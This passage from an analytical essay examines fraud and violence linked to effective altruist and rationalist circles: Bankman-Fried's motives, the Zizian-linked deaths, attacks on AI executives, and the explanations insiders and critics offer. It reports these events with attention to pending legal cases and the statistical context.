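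His own testimony supports neither reading. He denied committing fraud, whereas a proud believer might have claimed that the theft was justified. He blamed mistakes such as failing to appoint a risk team, and said well over a hundred times that he could not recall something. Kaplan found that he had repeatedly committed perjury. Any defendant facing decades in prison has a reason to lie, so the testimony is weak evidence of why he took the money.

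Sam Bankman-Fried was probably a believer who also wanted power and did not think ordinary honesty applied to him. Caroline Ellison said he gave himself a 5 per cent chance of becoming president. Because he expected to use money and influence for good, he rarely had to choose between his ambition and his ideals. At sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said Bankman-Fried was sorry only about having made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

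### The Zizians and six deaths

Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, moved to the San Francisco area hoping to join the effective altruist and rationalist movements. She attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning techniques, until its staff became worried and stopped inviting her. She theorized that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and can each be good or evil. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against the centre, which the protesters accused of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donations. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that described her circle as a cult and called its members "Zizians". Ramer (2026) reports in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that LaSota rejects the name and that her lawyers deny she and her friends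 formed a cult.

People in LaSota's circle tend to be vegans who regard killing animals as a terrible crime. They also drew on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The theory implies that it can be an advantage to be someone who never gives in to threats, because nobody then gains by threatening you. The circle reportedly took this as a reason to resist coercion almost regardless of the consequences. But the policy can deter only people who know about it, and a landlord trying to collect rent probably wouldn't.

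Six people have died in incidents linked to the group.

| Date and place | Who died | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group | Her landlord, Curtis Lind, said he shot her while she and others were attacking him. Two of the alleged attackers face trial in January 2027 |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026. She denies it |
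| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Prosecutors charged an associate of the group with murder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland |

No court had convicted anyone over these deaths by the autumn of 2026. The evidence against Michelle Zajko seems largely circumstantial. ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege she "executed" her mother in her childhood playroom. But the district attorney said that if she did not pull the trigger, she was on the side of those who did. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he acknowledged there was still no "smoking gun".

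In the Vermont case, prosecutors allege that Youngblut opened fire on Maland during a traffic stop. Youngblut could face the death penalty. In July, Youngblut's lawyers wrote that there were reasons to doubt the officers' accounts (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September, at the first hearing in more than a year, the judge said she would supervise the slow exchange of evidence herself (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

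The charges against LaSota concern guns, drugs, trespassing and obstructing an investigation, not murder. She will represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*).

Even if every defendant is guilty, belief may not explain every death. Prosecutors say Lind's killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the first attack, which would be a practical motive like the one behind Aum Shinrikyo's murder of a member who might go to the police. Michelle Zajko had fallen out with her parents. But greed can hardly have been the group's attraction, because members gave up a lot to join. Bauckholt left a well-paid job at a trading firm and cut off her friends before she died.

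### Threats and attacks on AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that had blocked the company's doors. Nobody at OpenAI was hurt. Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. Members feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI developers, so they warned the police and the companies.

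In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and named other executives. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack. It said the man had posted on its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

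Any campaign would condemn an attack after it happened, so the condemnation is weak evidence about its members. Stop AI's decision to report its own co-founder is stronger evidence, because it came before anyone had been shot and was bound to embarrass the group.

Such attacks can have motives other than fear of extinction. Also that April, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers".

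Someone who sincerely thinks a company is about to kill everyone can easily come to see violence as self-defence. Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, rejects that conclusion. He argues that attacking one developer would not stop the others and would discredit the people trying to get governments to act. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Critics saw this as a call to violence. He replied that states enforcing a treaty are different from individuals taking the law into their own hands. The same distinction applies to most laws, but a frightened reader may not keep it in mind.

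### How insiders explain it

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, interviewed former members of several damaging groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk* magazine, 2025). Brennan thinks the rationalist movement's founding essays attract people who want someone to teach them to think better and give them a part in saving the world. Most rationalists find that nobody can do this for them and get on with their lives, but a few find a leader who says he can.

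Brennan found that isolation made these groups worse, as did spending long hours analysing one another's minds. Members with ordinary jobs and outside friends had people who would tell them when an idea was absurd. Groups that had to make working products, such as software, were also regularly reminded that they could be wrong. But FTX had a product, and its leaders constantly dealt with regulators, investors and journalists. They were isolated in a narrower sense, because a small circle who mostly lived together kept the important facts to themselves.

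Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, puts less weight on ideas. In a 2023 post, *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy*, he argues that people do extreme things mainly because they want to belong to a group with demanding standards. Each member sees the others making sacrifices and fears seeming less committed. Those who object leave, which makes the people who stay look more extreme to one another.

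Suppose a group has ten members, one at each level of commitment from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. If the two least committed leave, the average rises to 6.5, and if the next two leave, it reaches 7.5, although nobody has become more committed. Anyone who wants to fit in must now meet a higher standard.

This resembles Hoffer's account of mass movements, and it would explain why several of Bankman-Fried's colleagues took part in a fraud that they later said had tormented them. The theory fits a careful young programmer better than Bankman-Fried, who set the standard in his circle. Habryka gives the whole theory no more than about even odds of explaining these cases. Group pressure also works in banks and armies, so the theory doesn't show that rationalists are unusually vulnerable to it.

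### Warnings the movements had already published

Yudkowsky argued against doing evil for a good cause in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He accepted that a perfect reasoner might sometimes do good by breaking a moral rule. But he thought people run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution favoured ancestors who seized power while sincerely believing it was for the good of the tribe. In his view, the feeling that a crime would benefit everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would, and a person who knows this should follow the rule even when breaking it seems justified.

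Suppose that for every killing that would really save five lives, 19 others only seem as though they would. Someone who carried out all 20 would kill 20 people and save five, so never killing is better even judged purely by the number of lives.

This rule answers the argument that a vast goal outweighs the harm done to reach it, but only if people apply the rule to themselves. A clever reader may decide that his own judgment is less corrupted than most people's. The rule is also clearer about murder than about moving customers' money for what he expects to be a few weeks.

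In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He had co-founded two of effective altruism's most important organisations and later joined Anthropic. He wrote that people who maximise one thing are "asking for trouble by default", because they will neglect everything else, including things whose importance they haven't noticed. Effective altruists also disagree about what to maximise. Karnofsky thought the movement had mostly avoided disaster because its members were moderate people who did not apply the idea fully.

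That was a good diagnosis, but a movement can't depend on its members' moderation when one of them controls billions. Several of Alameda's early staff left in 2018 after disputes about Bankman-Fried's honesty and risk-taking, and *Time* reported in 2023 that some had warned leading effective altruists about him. The movement continued to take his money and promote him. Donors and charities elsewhere have made the same mistake with generous businessmen, which suggests that the movement acted partly out of self-interest and not only belief.

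### Gebru and Torres on the promise of utopia

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the ideas themselves are the problem. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven outlooks, including transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings through technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these outlooks descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. In their account, the promise of a future utopia lets developers excuse current harms, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power, while presenting themselves as humanity's protectors.

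Torres argued in 2021 that a believer in longtermism could justify an atrocity by pointing to the trillions of people who might live in the future. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging in a footnote that effective altruism may itself risk becoming fanatical.

Longtermists reply that most of them accept limits on what anyone may do for the future. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) says that violating people's rights is wrong even when it seems likely to produce a better outcome. Bankman-Fried had heard this kind of advice from people he admired, but nothing in the movement made him respect those limits.

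Other critics say the label groups together people who oppose each other. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the seven outlooks have varied politics and that tracing their origins can't refute them. The grouping covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to ban superhuman AI, and people who want to build it as fast as possible, so they can't all be using the same utopia to excuse the same conduct.

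Some of these cases fit the charge better than others. Bankman-Fried's reasoning, as Ellison described it, is close to what Torres fears. The man accused of attacking Altman's home apparently wanted to prevent a catastrophe, not to reach a paradise, and LaSota's circle was at least as angry about animals and about people it thought had wronged it. Gebru and Torres may well be right that a grand mission makes ordinary harms seem small to the companies, but a business with no mission can neglect those harms too.

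### A few offenders among many thousands

The effective altruist group Giving What We Can promotes a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income, which about 10,000 people had taken by 2025. Nobody knows how many rationalists and effective altruists there are in total, because the two movements overlap and neither keeps a list of members.

Prosecutors have charged five people with murder over the deaths linked to the Zizians. If all five are guilty, the two movements had 12.5 killers per 100,000 members a year between 2022 and 2025 if they have 10,000 members, or 2.5 if they have 50,000. The United States as a whole had about six homicides per 100,000 people a year. Starting the count in 2009, when LessWrong began, would lower either estimate for the movements by about three-quarters. The five also came from one small circle, so they are closer to one case than to five independent ones.

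These numbers give no good reason to suspect an ordinary member of violence. They also can't show that the movements are safe, because the average is a poor guide to what the rare person who acquires a lot of money or power will do. FTX's customers, investors and lenders lost about $11 billion, though the bankruptcy estate later repaid many customers. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, had given away a little over $4 billion in total by 2025.
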